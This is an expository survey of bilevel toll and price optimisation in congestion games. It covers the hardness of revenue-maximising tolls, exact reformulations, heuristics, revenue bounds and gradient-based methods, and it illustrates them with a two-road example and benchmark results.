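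Recent pricing methods mostly adopt only the first half of the approach, without comment. *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games* (2022) describes a Wardrop equilibrium as the usual model of how travellers respond to a leader. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) also starts from a large population in Wardrop equilibrium, and lists road tolls, cordon charges and prices for network links among its applications. This is harmless for commuters, but on a port road that two haulage firms dominate, it would lead the operator to charge 15 when the best toll is 20.

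*On Finding the Leader's Strategy in Quadratic Aggregative Stackelberg Pricing Games* (2023) instead models competition among individual followers. It searches for the leader's prices with a gradient-based method, computing the followers' Nash equilibrium using a central aggregator. This avoids the error from ignoring each follower's own effect on the aggregate, but the amount of computation per step still depends on the number of followers.

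Combining such a search with merged groups would be a natural next step, but no published work seems to have analysed it. Jacquot and colleagues bound the error in demand at a given price, which is enough for the 2e guarantee. The second-order result also requires the small game to predict how demand changes with price, and whether it does is still open. A small error in demand at each price doesn't ensure this, since the forecast can stay close to the true curve and still have a different slope at many points.

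## Finding the best prices with a proof of optimality

On the two roads, calculus shows that no toll beats 15. On a network with several tolls, an operator can try many combinations, but one left untried might bring in more. An exact method finds the best tolls and proves that no others bring in more. Exact methods usually use a single-level reformulation, which writes the equilibrium conditions as constraints so that general-purpose software can choose tolls and traffic together. This works on small networks but can be very slow on larger ones, and complexity theory suggests that no method will be fast on all of them.

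### Hard even without congestion

Roch and colleagues prove that finding the revenue-maximising tolls is strongly NP-hard even when travel times don't depend on traffic and a single driver takes the cheapest route from one place to another. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all travel times are small whole numbers. An earlier proof by Labbé, Marcotte and Savard covered only a version with minimum tolls and negative travel costs.

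The proof turns a logic puzzle into a road network. The puzzle has m clauses, each with three statements about yes-or-no variables, and a solution makes at least one statement in every clause true. In the network, the driver crosses m stages. Each has three toll roads, one per statement, and a free road that takes 1 minute. Between stages there is another toll road and a free road that takes 2 minutes. The toll roads take no time and the free trip takes m + 2(m − 1) = 3m − 2 minutes, so the operator can never collect more than 3m − 2 in tolls.

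Free shortcuts also link any two toll roads whose statements contradict each other. If the driver's route uses both roads, the shortcut limits the tolls between them. Revenue can reach 3m − 2 only on a route without contradictions, and such a route gives a solution to the puzzle. A fast method for setting tolls would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which no known method does.

Fixed travel times are a special case of travel times that depend on traffic, with a slope of zero, so the general problem with congestion is at least as hard as the problem with fixed travel times.

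### A guaranteed share of the best revenue

A fast method might still guarantee a certain share of the best revenue. Roch and colleagues give one for a single origin and destination without congestion. They compare revenue with an upper bound, which is the time of the quickest toll-free route minus the time of the quickest route when all tolls are zero. On the two roads without congestion, the bound is 20 − 10 = 10 per driver.

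The algorithm starts from the route that the driver would take at zero tolls. It then sets the toll on each toll road along that route, in order, as high as it can without making some free bypass cheaper. If the total falls short of the upper bound, certain bypasses must be limiting the tolls. The algorithm then builds two new routes, each of which takes some of those bypasses and keeps some of the toll roads, and repeats the process on both. In one example, the upper bound is 10 and the first route, with four toll roads, brings in 4. The two new routes bring in 7 and 9, and 9 is the best possible.

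With m toll roads, the algorithm always collects at least 1/(½ log₂ m + 1) of the upper bound, which is half with four toll roads and a sixth with 1,024. Roch and colleagues also construct networks on which even the best tolls collect no more than this share, so a better guarantee would need a tighter upper bound.

Later results limit what any fast algorithm could guarantee. Joret (2008), in *Stackelberg Network Pricing is Hard to Approximate*, proved that getting arbitrarily close to the best revenue is NP-hard. Briest and Khanna (2009), in *Improved Hardness of Approximation for Stackelberg Shortest-Path Pricing*, gave the first explicit threshold, a factor of 2 − o(1), where o(1) is a term that vanishes as the network grows. A fast algorithm therefore probably can't guarantee much more than half of the best revenue on every network. *Negative Prices in Network Pricing Games* (2019) still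 cited that threshold. These are worst-case results, and an ordinary road network may be much easier to price.

Some cases are easy. If the operator already knows which route the driver will take, a single pass along that route gives the best tolls. The problem is also easy with many groups of travellers if there is only one toll road and travel times are fixed. Each group accepts any toll up to the value of the time that the road saves it, and the best toll is one of those limits, so a hundred groups need at most a hundred trials. With many toll roads, the problem is hard even for one group. Anjos and Neto cite a 2024 paper by Bui, Carvalho and Neto on this difference, and work by van Hoesel and co-authors on other cases with fast exact algorithms.

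### Writing the equilibrium with on/off variables

In a Wardrop equilibrium, a road either carries no traffic from a group or lies on one of that group's cheapest routes. Beck, Labbé and Schmidt (2024), in *Toll Setting with Robust Wardrop Equilibrium Conditions Under Budgeted Uncertainty*, express this choice with a variable z that is either 0 or 1. For the tolled road in the two-road example, with π as the cost of the cheapest option, the constraints are

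f ≤ 10z,

0 ≤ 10 + f + τ − π ≤ M(1 − z).

If z = 1, the second line forces the tolled road to cost exactly π. If z = 0, the first line keeps everyone off the tolled road, and the second lets it cost up to M more than the cheapest option. The free road has a similar pair of constraints, and a network needs one pair for each combination of road and group. With ten groups, the Sioux Falls test network, which has 76 roads, needs 760 on/off variables.

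If the constant M is too small, the constraints may exclude the best tolls without any warning. Beck and colleagues derive safe values from the facts that a group never puts more than its own demand on a road and that no route costs more than it would with the most traffic and the highest tolls. On the two roads with tolls up to 30, this gives M = 10 + 10 + 30 = 50.

A large M makes the proof of optimality slow. Solvers start by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound on revenue, and then split the problem into cases until the bound meets the best solution found. With M = 50 and fractional z, the constraints allow a toll of 30 with 6.25 thousand drivers, for revenue of 187.5, while the true maximum is 75. Here M = 0 would be safe and give the right answer immediately, because the two roads cost the same at every toll from 0 to 30, but an operator would have to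 solve the game to know that.

Beck and colleagues add constraints that shorten the search. One prevents a group from using a road in both directions. Another sets the toll on every unused road to its cap, because many tolls on an unused road give the same revenue and the solver would otherwise examine them separately.

Even so, they solved only the smallest of four revenue problems on the full Sioux Falls network within an hour. That problem, with five groups and four toll roads, took 138 seconds. With ten groups and eight toll roads, the solver stopped with an upper bound four times the revenue it had found. When the aim was to relieve the worst bottleneck, all four problems took under five minutes. Both versions have the same equilibrium constraints, so much of the difficulty comes from the revenue, which is the product of two unknowns, the toll and the traffic.

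### Replacing the on/off variables with one inequality

Anjos and Neto avoid on/off variables by using Beckmann's potential, which the drivers' equilibrium minimises. They assume that the travel time on road a is β_a + α_a f_a, so the potential is

B(f, τ) = Σ_a (α_a f_a²/2 + (β_a + τ_a) f_a).

The dual problem, which bounds the minimum from below, chooses a cost λ_a for each road and a trip cost π_k for each group k. Its value is

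Σ_k π_k d_k − Σ_a (λ_a − β_a − τ_a)²/(2α_a),

where d_k is the number of travellers in group k, and π_k may not exceed the total λ along any route open to that group. Roads with α_a = 0 drop out of the second sum and need λ_a ≤ β_a + τ_a.

The potential of any feasible flow is at least as high as the objective of any feasible dual solution, and the two are equal only at the optimum. We can therefore ensure a flow is an equilibrium by requiring that the flow and the dual solution are feasible and that the potential is no greater than the dual objective.

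At equilibrium, λ_a is simply the cost of the road, α_a f_a + β_a + τ_a. Substituting this turns each squared term into α_a f_a²/2, and the third requirement becomes

Σ_a τ_a f_a + Σ_a (α_a f_a² + β_a f_a) ≤ Σ_k π_k d_k.

The left side is the total cost of all trips, counting both tolls and travel time. The right side is what that total would be if each trip cost only as much as its group's cheapest route. No trip can cost less than that, so the inequality holds only if every traveller is already on a cheapest route, which is Wardrop's condition.

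The first sum is the operator's revenue R. Writing it as a separate variable gives the whole pricing problem:

maximise R, subject to

R + Σ_a (α_a f_a² + β_a f_a) ≤ Σ_k π_k d_k,

π_k ≤ the total cost of each route open to group k,

R = Σ_a τ_a f_a,

with feasible flows and allowed tolls. The first constraint is convex, and the second is linear in flows and tolls. All the nonconvexity sits in the last equation, which says that revenue equals toll times flow.

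For the two roads, the constraints are

R + 3f² − 50f + 400 ≤ 10π, π ≤ 10 + f + τ, π ≤ 40 − 2f, R = τf.

If we drop the last equation, the first and third constraints still give R ≤ 30f − 3f², which is at most 75. This upper bound is exact before any search begins, while the on/off version starts with an upper bound of 187.5.

That doesn't happen in general. Suppose two groups of a thousand drivers share one uncongested toll road, which saves the first group 10 minutes and the second 24. Without the last equation, the upper bound is 34, as if the operator could charge each group its own limit. With a single toll for everyone, the operator can collect at most 24.

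To close such gaps, a solver replaces R = τf with linear bounds that hold over a range of tolls and flows, then splits the range into smaller pieces. The largest error of these bounds is a quarter of the product of the toll range and the flow range. For flows between 0 and 10, that is 75 with tolls up to 30 and 37.5 with tolls up to 15, so a lower cap on tolls gives the solver tighter bounds to start from.

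A network can have a huge number of routes, but only a few of the route constraints affect the solution. Anjos and Neto start with each group's cheapest routes at zero tolls and at the highest allowed tolls. After each solution, they use a shortest-path calculation to find the routes that violate their constraints, add those routes, and solve again. When no route violates its constraint, the tolls are optimal. On their main test network, this took at most five rounds and 11 added routes.

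### The highest toll worth trying

An operator without a legal cap on tolls still needs a finite range to choose from. Anjos and Neto compute one from the free routes. In the two-road example, the free road takes 40 minutes if all ten thousand drivers use it, so no driver ever has to accept a trip worse than that. The tolled road takes at least 10 minutes, so a toll worth more than 30 minutes collects nothing and the operator can ignore it.

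For a network, the method finds each group's fastest toll-free route under the heaviest traffic that its roads could ever carry, and takes the longest of these travel times. The limit for a toll road is that time minus the road's own travel time when empty. This limit can be loose, because one remote group with a very long toll-free route raises it for every toll road on the map. In all the test cases, the computed limit was above the regulatory cap.

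### Results on test networks

Anjos and Neto compared the two formulations on a 12-node, 36-road part of the Sioux Falls network. The 55 test problems had 4 to 132 groups and 2 to 10 toll roads. They ran the commercial solver Gurobi on a laptop processor for up to 1,800 seconds per problem. They set the regulatory cap for each toll road equal to the road's original travel time when empty.

| Cap on tolls | Solved with the duality formulation | Average time | Solved with on/off variables | Average time |
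|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the regulatory cap | 55 | 5 s | 41 | 61 s |
| Regulatory cap | 52 | 25 s | 33 | 206 s |
| No regulatory cap | 23 | 404 s | 8 | 1,149 s |

The averages are geometric means that count unsolved problems as 1,800 seconds.

At the regulatory cap, the on/off formulation often found the best prices but could not prove they were optimal. When it ran out of time after finding a solution, that solution was always within 0.9 per cent of the best possible revenue, but the formulation's upper bound on revenue was typically 21 per cent too high, and once 111 per cent. It found no solution on eight problems, while the duality formulation always found one.

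The number of groups was a poor predictor of difficulty. The duality formulation solved all five problems with 132 groups in 36 seconds or less, but did not finish one with 8 groups and ten toll roads after examining 3.7 million cases. It was also sometimes slower than the older method, taking 1,268 seconds instead of 874 on a problem with 8 groups and six toll roads.

A likely reason is that the best tolls often equal the cap, which leaves the solver little to search for. In the smallest problem, doubling the cap from half its regulatory level to the full level nearly doubled revenue, from 5,981 to 11,787, which suggests that the best tolls stayed at the cap. Without the cap, the solver has to balance the revenue from each toll against the traffic it drives away, and neither formulation finished on 31 of the 55 problems. Where both had found some tolls, the remaining gaps averaged 20 per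 cent for the on/off version and 38 per cent for the duality version, so here the older on/off version had found better tolls.

The good results therefore mostly describe a regulated operator. Among problems that the solver finished at all three settings, revenue without the regulatory cap was a median of 2.3 times, and up to six times, the revenue with the cap halved. The solver is therefore least likely to find an exact answer for the operators who would gain the most from one.

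The comparison on larger networks used the regulatory cap again:

| Network | Nodes | Roads | Problems | Solved with the duality formulation | Solved with on/off variables | Route heuristic equals the best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Sioux Falls | 12 | 36 | 55 | 52 | 33 | 55 |
| Full Sioux Falls | 24 | 76 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 52 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 74 | 258 | 60 | 26 | 0 | 59 |

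On the Massachusetts network, the on/off formulation produced no solution at all for 45 of the 60 problems.

### Good tolls without the proof

The last column of the table is for a heuristic that Anjos and Neto built from the same ideas. It lets drivers use only a short list of routes and adds routes that they would prefer under the current solution. It imposes Wardrop's condition directly by requiring that, for each listed route, either the traffic or the extra cost over the cheapest route is zero. Solvers can handle such either-or rules without a constant M.

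The heuristic took an average of 0.4 seconds on the small network, 11.5 on the full Sioux Falls network and 8.4 on the Massachusetts network. It found the optimum in 113 of the 115 problems whose optimum is known, and came within 0.2 per cent of it in the other two. A second heuristic, based on the duality formulation, was about as accurate on the small network but much slower.

Neither heuristic proves that its tolls are optimal. When it stops, the drivers are in equilibrium, but a route missing from its list might have carried more paying traffic. The result can therefore depend on the starting list. When Anjos and Neto started only from the routes that drivers choose at the highest tolls, the faster heuristic missed the optimum in 11 of 53 problems, once by 11 per cent of revenue. Drivers avoid the toll roads at those tolls, so the list lacked the routes that bring in revenue. Adding the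 routes that drivers choose at zero tolls fixed this.

### An upper bound from two equilibria

An operator with heuristic tolls would like to know how much revenue they might be missing. Anjos and Neto derive an upper bound from the potential. Let Φ(τ) be the smallest value of the potential at tolls τ, and let τ_max be the highest allowed tolls. If f is the equilibrium at tolls τ, then

R = B(f, τ) − B(f, 0) ≤ Φ(τ_max) − Φ(0).

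The equality holds because tolls enter the potential only as toll times flow. The inequality holds because B(f, τ) equals Φ(τ), which never falls when tolls rise, and B(f, 0) is at least the minimum Φ(0).

On the two roads, the minimum of the potential is 150 when the toll is zero and 300 when it is 30. Revenue is therefore at most the difference, 150, while the true maximum is 75. If the toll is capped at 15, the minimum at the cap is 262.5 and the bound falls to 112.5. With a cap of 5, the bound is 45.8 and the true maximum is 41.7.

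The bound Φ(τ_max) − Φ(0) is the area under the response map, because a slight rise in the toll increases Φ by the rise times the traffic. An operator would collect this much by charging each driver the highest toll that driver would accept. With one toll for all drivers, revenue is only the area of a rectangle under the response map. If the map is a straight line and the toll has no cap, the largest such rectangle has half the area of the triangle under the line, which explains the factor of two.

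Without congestion, the region under the response map is a rectangle of area 100, and an optimistic operator can collect all of it. The bound is then the same as the one Roch and colleagues use, the travel time on the quickest toll-free route minus the travel time on the quickest route when all tolls are zero.

Computing the bound takes only two equilibria, however many tolls there are, and the argument works for any game with such a potential, including one with nonlinear travel times. On the Chicago regional network, where one equilibrium took about 500 seconds, an operator could compute the bound in about 17 minutes. The bound must remain valid even though the computed equilibria are approximate. An approximate equilibrium gives a value slightly above the minimum, which is harmless for Φ(τ_max), but for Φ(0) the operator needs a lower bound, such as the dual value.

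Under a tight cap, the bound could be enough. If tolls on the two roads were capped at 5 and the operator charged 4.50 and collected 38.25, the bound of 45.8 would show that no allowed toll could raise revenue by more than a fifth. Without a cap, the bound would not rule out doubling the revenue, even if the operator already charged the best toll.

### Where the exact route is practical

With the duality formulation, an operator with a regulatory cap and up to ten toll roads can expect a proven optimum within minutes for most networks with a few dozen roads. At 258 roads, the solver finished fewer than half of the test problems within half an hour. A company that sets its tolls once a year could let the solver run for days, which might solve some of the rest. The Chicago network has about 150 times as many roads as the largest network tested, and these results give no reason to expect the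 exact method to work there.

The operator could instead model a single corridor, or use the exact method on a small network to check a heuristic before applying the heuristic to a large one. The duality formulation also requires travel times that are linear in traffic and the same travel cost for everyone on a road. Beck and colleagues' formulation allows nonlinear travel times, costs that depend on traffic on other roads, and separate costs and tolls for cars and lorries, but their experiments also used linear travel times.

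Both teams wrote out their reformulations by hand, but newer software automates this step. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents BLVPY, a Python package in which the user writes the operator's problem and the players' problem almost as they appear on paper. The players' problem must be convex, as Beckmann's potential is, and BLVPY checks this from how the user built the formula. It then adds the equilibrium conditions as constraints and passes the result to a general nonlinear solver. Zhu and Boedecker report that PAO, an older Python package, no longer receives updates, and that BilevelJuMP, a Julia package, accepts quadratic but not general nonlinear objectives for the players. The potential is quadratic when travel times are linear in traffic.

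The either-or conditions of an equilibrium are hard for nonlinear solvers to handle, so BLVPY relaxes them. It lets the players' objective exceed its minimum by at most ε, solves the problem, then reduces ε tenfold and solves again, starting from the last solution. By default, ε goes from 0.1 to one millionth. If the players' objective is strongly convex with constant μ, their choices are within √(2ε/μ) of the true equilibrium. In the two-road example, μ is 3, so the final choices are within one driver of the equilibrium.

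BLVPY doesn't prove that the prices are optimal, because the solvers it uses search only locally. In *Newton-type method for bilevel programs with linear lower level problem*, Mefo Kue, Raasch and Zemkoho (2020) also don't prove optimality for tolls without congestion. They look for stationary points, where small changes bring no first-order gain, because the possible combinations of tolls and responses form several joined pieces instead of one convex region.

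A local search can miss the best toll, as in the earlier example with 8 thousand drivers who value an hour at 12 euros and 2 thousand who value it at 24. Under a legal cap of 8 euros, the best toll is the cap, which brings in 16 thousand euros. Unless the user supplies a starting point, BLVPY begins halfway between the lowest and highest allowed toll, at 4 euros. Revenue there rises as the toll falls, so a local search would most likely stop at 3 euros, which brings in 15 thousand. Starting from several tolls would probably find both peaks, but an operator with ten tolls can't try enough starting points to be sure of finding the best combination.

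## Improving prices by gradient steps

On a network too large for an exact method, the operator can start from any allowed prices, work out which small changes would raise revenue, make them and repeat. Each step needs only the equilibrium at the current prices and how it shifts when the prices change. The search usually ends at prices that no small change can improve, though they may not be the best prices overall.

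### The slope of revenue

On the two roads, where f = 10 − τ/3 thousand drivers pay the toll τ, revenue changes with the toll at the rate

dR/dτ = f + τ f′(τ).

At a toll of 9, f is 7 and f′ is −1/3, so the slope is 7 − 3 = 4. An operator who raises the toll by half the slope each time goes from 9 to 11, 12.3 and 13.2. Each step removes a third of the remaining distance to the best toll, 15.

With several prices, f′ becomes a matrix J, the sensitivity of the equilibrium. It has one row for each quantity the players choose and one column for each price. The slope becomes the hypergradient, the derivative of the operator's objective with respect to prices, including the shift in the equilibrium:

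hypergradient = ∂R/∂τ + Jᵀ ∂R/∂f.

The first term is easy to compute because, for posted prices, it is current use. J takes much more computation. In the electric-car game, with 48,000 unknowns and 24 hourly prices, J would have more than a million entries. The operator could estimate J by raising one price at a time and recomputing the equilibrium, but one step would then require computing 25 equilibria, or about three and a half days at 3 hours and 26 minutes each.

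### Differentiating the equilibrium or the solver

Implicit differentiation uses the condition that holds at every equilibrium. For the two roads, that condition is 3f − 30 + τ = 0. Differentiating it with respect to τ gives 3f′ + 1 = 0, so f′ = −1/3.

For a general game, the condition is that the projection iteration h leaves the equilibrium unchanged, f = h(τ, f). Differentiating both sides gives

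J = (I − ∂h/∂f)⁻¹ ∂h/∂τ.

On the two roads with a step of 0.1, h = 0.7f + 3 − 0.1τ, so J = −0.1/(1 − 0.7) = −1/3, as before.

The obstacle is inverting the matrix, which in a road network has at least one row for each origin–destination pair. Chicago Sketch, a simplified map of the Chicago region, has 93,512 pairs, so the matrix would take about 70 gigabytes to store. *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games* reports that implicit differentiation ran out of memory on this network. On a Barcelona network with 7,865 pairs, the method diverged after five steps because rounding errors made it pick the wrong set of independent routes.

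An operator can avoid computing the inverse by using the series 1/(1 − 0.7) = 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, which also works for matrices. Stopping after five terms gives a sensitivity of −0.277 instead of −0.333.

The second approach differentiates the solver itself. A slightly higher toll changes every iterate, and on the two roads the change s per unit of toll follows

s_new = 0.7s − 0.1.

Starting from zero, s takes the values −0.1, −0.17 and −0.219 in the first three iterations and approaches −1/3. After five iterations it is −0.277, the sum of the first five terms of the series.

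Automatic differentiation software can do this for any program built from simple operations. It usually works backwards through the stored iterations, and the amount of computation then hardly depends on the number of prices. For the route-choice program in *Differentiable Bilevel Programming*, the backward pass takes at most about a third more arithmetic than the forward pass. But the software has to store every iteration, which becomes a problem when reaching equilibrium takes thousands of them. Carrying s forward alongside f avoids this storage, although it requires computing one column of s for each price.

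### BIG Hype's two loops

BIG Hype, the algorithm of Grontas and colleagues, updates the equilibrium and the sensitivity together in this forward way. In the inner loop, the players receive the current prices, then repeatedly update their choices and use the latest choices to update their sensitivities. In the outer loop, the operator collects the choices and sensitivities and computes the hypergradient from them. It then takes a gradient step on the prices and projects them back into the allowed range.

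Suppose the toll on the two roads is 20, which is too high, and the inner loop starts with all ten thousand drivers on the tolled road and s = 0.

| Inner iterations | Drivers on the tolled road (thousands) | Sensitivity s | Estimated slope of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.60 | −0.170 | +3.20 |
| 5 | 4.45 | −0.277 | −1.09 |
| 10 | 3.52 | −0.324 | −2.96 |
| 20 | 3.34 | −0.333 | −3.32 |
| Exact | 3.33 | −0.333 | −3.33 |

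An operator who stopped after two iterations would raise the toll further, which is the wrong direction. After five iterations, the estimated slope has the right sign but is only a third of its true size.

Starting from the choices and sensitivities at the previous prices shortens the inner loop. Grontas and colleagues also shrink the tolerance as the search goes on. Their convergence proof requires the step lengths to add up to infinity, so that the prices can move any distance, while the sum of step length times tolerance stays finite. In their experiments, the step length and tolerance both shrink like (k + 1)^−0.51 at step k, so their product shrinks like (k + 1)^−1.02, just fast enough for the sum to be finite.

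The sensitivity also depends on which limits the players have reached. A car that charges at full power in equilibrium doesn't react to a slightly lower price, but a sensitivity computed from an iterate below that limit would wrongly include a reaction. For general games, BIG Hype therefore updates only the choices until they are close to the equilibrium, and then starts updating the sensitivities.

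If costs are quadratic and the players' only constraints are equations, such as a fixed number of trips, J is the same at every price and one inner iteration per price step is enough. This is true of the two roads as long as both carry traffic.

### Why the work per player stays the same

In an aggregative game, where others matter to a player only through a total, the sensitivity update needs only totals as well. Suppose N equal haulage firms make the ten thousand trips, and let s_i be the sensitivity of firm i's trips on the tolled road and S the sum over all firms. With step size γ, each firm computes

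s_i,new = s_i − γ(3s_i + 3S + 1).

The first term in the bracket comes from the firm's own trips, the second from total traffic and the third from the toll. The operator adds up the s_i and broadcasts S, so the amount of computation each firm does doesn't depend on the number of firms. For two firms, S converges to −2/9, the slope of the response map f = (80 − 2τ)/9.

The total work still grows with the number of players unless they compute in parallel. The number of iterations can grow too, because the largest safe step shrinks as firms are added.

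### The demand-response experiment

Grontas and colleagues tested BIG Hype on an operator that sells electricity to smart buildings with batteries. For each period of the next day, the operator chooses a base price and the rate at which the price rises with total demand. Limits on the average base price and average rate keep the operator from setting them all to the maximum. The buildings meet their electricity needs at the lowest cost they can, including the cost of battery wear.

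Total demand must not exceed the grid's capacity. The operator gives each building a share of this capacity and optimises the shares along with the prices, so that the players' game has no shared limit.

They compared BIG Hype with the on/off formulation, solved by Gurobi, on a laptop:

| Buildings | Periods | On/off formulation | BIG Hype | BIG Hype, one processor per building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
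| 1 | 8 | 4 hours | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 | 24 | 6 hours, 0.4% worse | 14 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 2 | 24 | 6 hours, 31% worse | 12 seconds | 7 seconds |

In the first row, BIG Hype's revenue was 0.1 per cent below Gurobi's. Gurobi was set to stop once it had proved its answer was within 5 per cent of the optimum, and it seems to have done so in this row before its time ran out. If so, BIG Hype's revenue was also within about 5 per cent of the optimum. The other rows show only that BIG Hype found better prices than Gurobi had found when its time ran out.

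These problems are tiny, and one with a single building isn't a game. Grontas and colleagues also tested up to 100 buildings and found that the time per iteration stayed constant. They counted only the slowest building's time in each iteration, as if every building had its own processor.

In a test with nine buildings, loose tolerances made the prices oscillate and required slightly more price steps than strict ones. But they took fewer inner iterations in total, which is where the buildings do most of their computation.

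### Replacing the sensitivity with a penalty

Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, avoid J altogether. They let the operator choose the players' actions too, but charge a penalty λ for each unit by which a player's cost exceeds its minimum. On the two roads, Beckmann's potential B can play the part of that cost. With Φ(τ) as its minimum at toll τ, the operator maximises

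τf − λ(B(f, τ) − Φ(τ)).

At a given toll the best flow is f_λ = 10 − τ/3 + τ/(3λ), slightly above the equilibrium f. The slope with respect to the toll is then

f_λ − λ(f_λ − f) = f_λ − τ/3.

The true slope is f − τ/3, so the error is τ/(3λ). At a toll of 15, the error is 0.5 with λ = 10 and 0.05 with λ = 100. The operator solves one problem with the penalty and one for the true equilibrium, and needs no second derivatives.

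Niu and colleagues prove that with k players the method reaches a point where the operator's slope is below ε after on the order of k² ε⁻⁶ gradient evaluations, or very slightly more. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 64, and doubling the number of players multiplies it by four. For 2,000 car owners the bound is a weak guarantee, although actual runs may be much faster.

The proof assumes that each player's cost is strongly convex in the price τ and the player's own choice together. The product of price and use is not strongly convex in this sense, but adding a large enough multiple of τ² to every cost makes the assumption hold without changing anyone's choice.

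### A smooth path to the equilibrium

Differentiating a projection step can itself mean solving a quadratic program. *Differentiable Bilevel Programming* replaces it with the imitative logit dynamic, a model of drivers who shift each day towards cheaper routes that others already use. If p_k is the share of a group's drivers on route k and c_k its cost, the next day's share is

p_k e^(−r c_k) / Σ_j p_j e^(−r c_j),

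where r sets how fast drivers react. On the two roads at a toll of 15, with r = 0.1 and 9 thousand drivers on the tolled road at first, the next days bring 7.31, 5.76, 5.20 and 5.05 thousand. The end point is the exact Wardrop equilibrium, provided that r is small enough. Each step is a short formula without kinks, which automatic differentiation handles easily.

A route without drivers never gains any under this rule, so the starting point has to put some drivers on every route that might carry traffic at some price. On large networks, the program adds routes as they become attractive.

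The first of two algorithms built on the dynamic runs it to a near-equilibrium before each step by the operator. In the second, the operator and the drivers move at the same time, and the operator looks only a fixed number of days ahead. The main experiments concern road expansion, where the planner minimises travel time plus building costs. The percentages give how far the result lies above a lower bound on that total:

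| Network | No expansion | Implicit differentiation | Logit, run to near-equilibrium | Logit, 10 days ahead | Dual annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 28.63% | 2.83% in 117 s | 2.83% in 19 s | 3.23% in 1.3 s | 2.83% in 1,436 s |
| Barcelona | 4.33% | diverged | 2.62% in 7.3 min | 2.67% in 1.4 min | 3.00% in 514 min |
| Chicago Sketch | 6.92% | out of memory | 3.39% in 81 min | 3.40% in 4.4 min | 3.48% in 2,244 min |

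Dual annealing is a random search that uses no gradients. On the two larger networks, the 10-day version came within 0.05 percentage points of the first algorithm in a small fraction of the time, but nobody has proved that it converges.

Ignoring how drivers react may do more harm when the goal is to maximize revenue than when it is to minimize travel time. A toll company that ignores the reaction has no reason to stop raising the toll, while a planner who ignores it still has a reason to widen a road.

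### Looking only a few steps ahead

Li and colleagues use this shortcut to bound the best revenue. In the T-step Cournot problem, the players are in equilibrium, and the operator chooses the best prices assuming the players will respond to a change with only T iterations. In the T-step monopoly problem, the operator also chooses where the players start, and they then have T iterations to move away from that point.

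The Cournot problem gives a lower bound, because its prices and equilibrium are an outcome the operator could bring about. The monopoly problem gives an upper bound, because the operator could start the players at the true equilibrium, where they would stay.

For the two roads, with the projection iteration and a step of 0.1, let q = 0.7^T, where T is the number of iterations. In the Cournot problem, the operator uses a sensitivity of −(1 − q)/3 instead of −1/3, and setting the slope of revenue to zero gives a toll of 30/(2 − q). In the monopoly problem, the operator starts with all drivers on the tolled road. After T iterations, 10 − (1 − q)τ/3 thousand remain there, so the highest revenue is 75/(1 − q).

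| T | Toll in the Cournot problem | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 53.3 | 250 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 74.4 | 90.2 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 74.98 | 77.2 |
| 20 | 15.01 | 75.00 | 75.06 |

When T is small, the toll is too high, because the operator counts only the drivers who leave within T iterations. At T = 5 the toll is 16.4 instead of 15, which lowers revenue by less than 1 per cent because revenue is flat near its peak. The upper bound does not benefit from this flatness and tightens more slowly, but at T = 10 it is still far tighter than the bound of 150 obtained from the potential at the highest and lowest tolls.

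Li and colleagues prove that both gaps shrink at a geometric rate, here 0.7 per iteration, apart from a factor of T + 1 in the upper bound. The proof requires revenue to be strongly concave in the prices, so it doesn't cover revenue functions with several peaks. They solve both problems, accept the Cournot prices if the gap is small, and otherwise increase T.

One test used a small road network where widening a bridge slows everyone down. With T = 0, the planner invested heavily in the bridge, and the total cost was 38.8. With T = 1, the planner left the bridge alone, and the total cost was 28.9, the best possible.

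The other bound is valid only if it comes from the global optimum of the monopoly problem, which can have several local optima. For costs it is a lower bound, and it can't fall as T grows, because any outcome the planner can reach with T + 1 iterations can also be reached with T by starting the players one iteration further along. But the reported values fall from 27.1 at T = 1 to 26.8 at T = 2, so the value at T = 1 can't be the global optimum.

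The logit dynamic doesn't suit the monopoly problem. If the operator starts with every driver on the tolled road, no driver ever moves to the free road, so the upper bound on revenue stays at ten times the toll cap for any T.

In *Bilevel optimization in flow networks*, Li and colleagues, a different team, also change tolls before the traffic has settled. Their method passes estimates of how total travel time depends on the flow between neighbouring junctions, and updates each road's toll using only these local estimates. On random networks the tolls reduced travel time, but the number of updates needed for a given reduction grew with the square of the number of roads. The tolls generally don't converge to a single best set.

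### Smoothing the revenue cliff

Gradient steps fail on the two roads without congestion, where everyone pays a toll below 10 and no one pays a higher one. Traffic doesn't change with the toll on either side of 10, so J is zero and the slope of revenue equals the traffic. At a toll of 5.5 the traffic is 10, and an operator who moves by a tenth of the slope raises the toll to 6.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 and then 10.5. At 10.5 revenue and its slope are both zero, so the search stops.

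A logit choice model removes the cliff. It assumes that drivers judge costs imperfectly, so that

f = 10 / (1 + e^(θ(τ − 10))).

The sensitivity θ measures how sharply drivers react to a difference of one minute. Using a finite θ changes the equilibrium itself, whereas the imitative logit dynamic ends at the exact equilibrium. Setting the derivative of revenue to zero shows that the best toll satisfies τ = 10 − ln(θτ − 1)/θ and raises 10(τ − 1/θ) in revenue.

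| θ | Best toll | Revenue in the smoothed model | Revenue at that toll if drivers judge exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.05 | 70.5 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 9.55 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| 100 | 9.93 | 99.2 | 99.3 |

The smoothed toll always lies below the cliff, which leaves a safety margin. If drivers actually have a sensitivity of 1, an operator who charges 9.99 collects about 50 instead of 99.9.

A large θ approximates the true problem more closely but brings back the difficulty with gradient steps. With θ = 10, the slope of revenue is about 10 at a toll of 9 and −245 at a toll of 10. A step length that moves the toll from 8 to 9 would move it from 10 to −14.5. The operator can start with a small θ and increase it gradually, starting each search from the previous answer and taking shorter steps.

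Tikhonov regularisation also smooths the game, by adding to each option a small penalty that grows with the option's use. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, and the method then shrinks it to zero. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) applies this method to followers whose choices limit one another.

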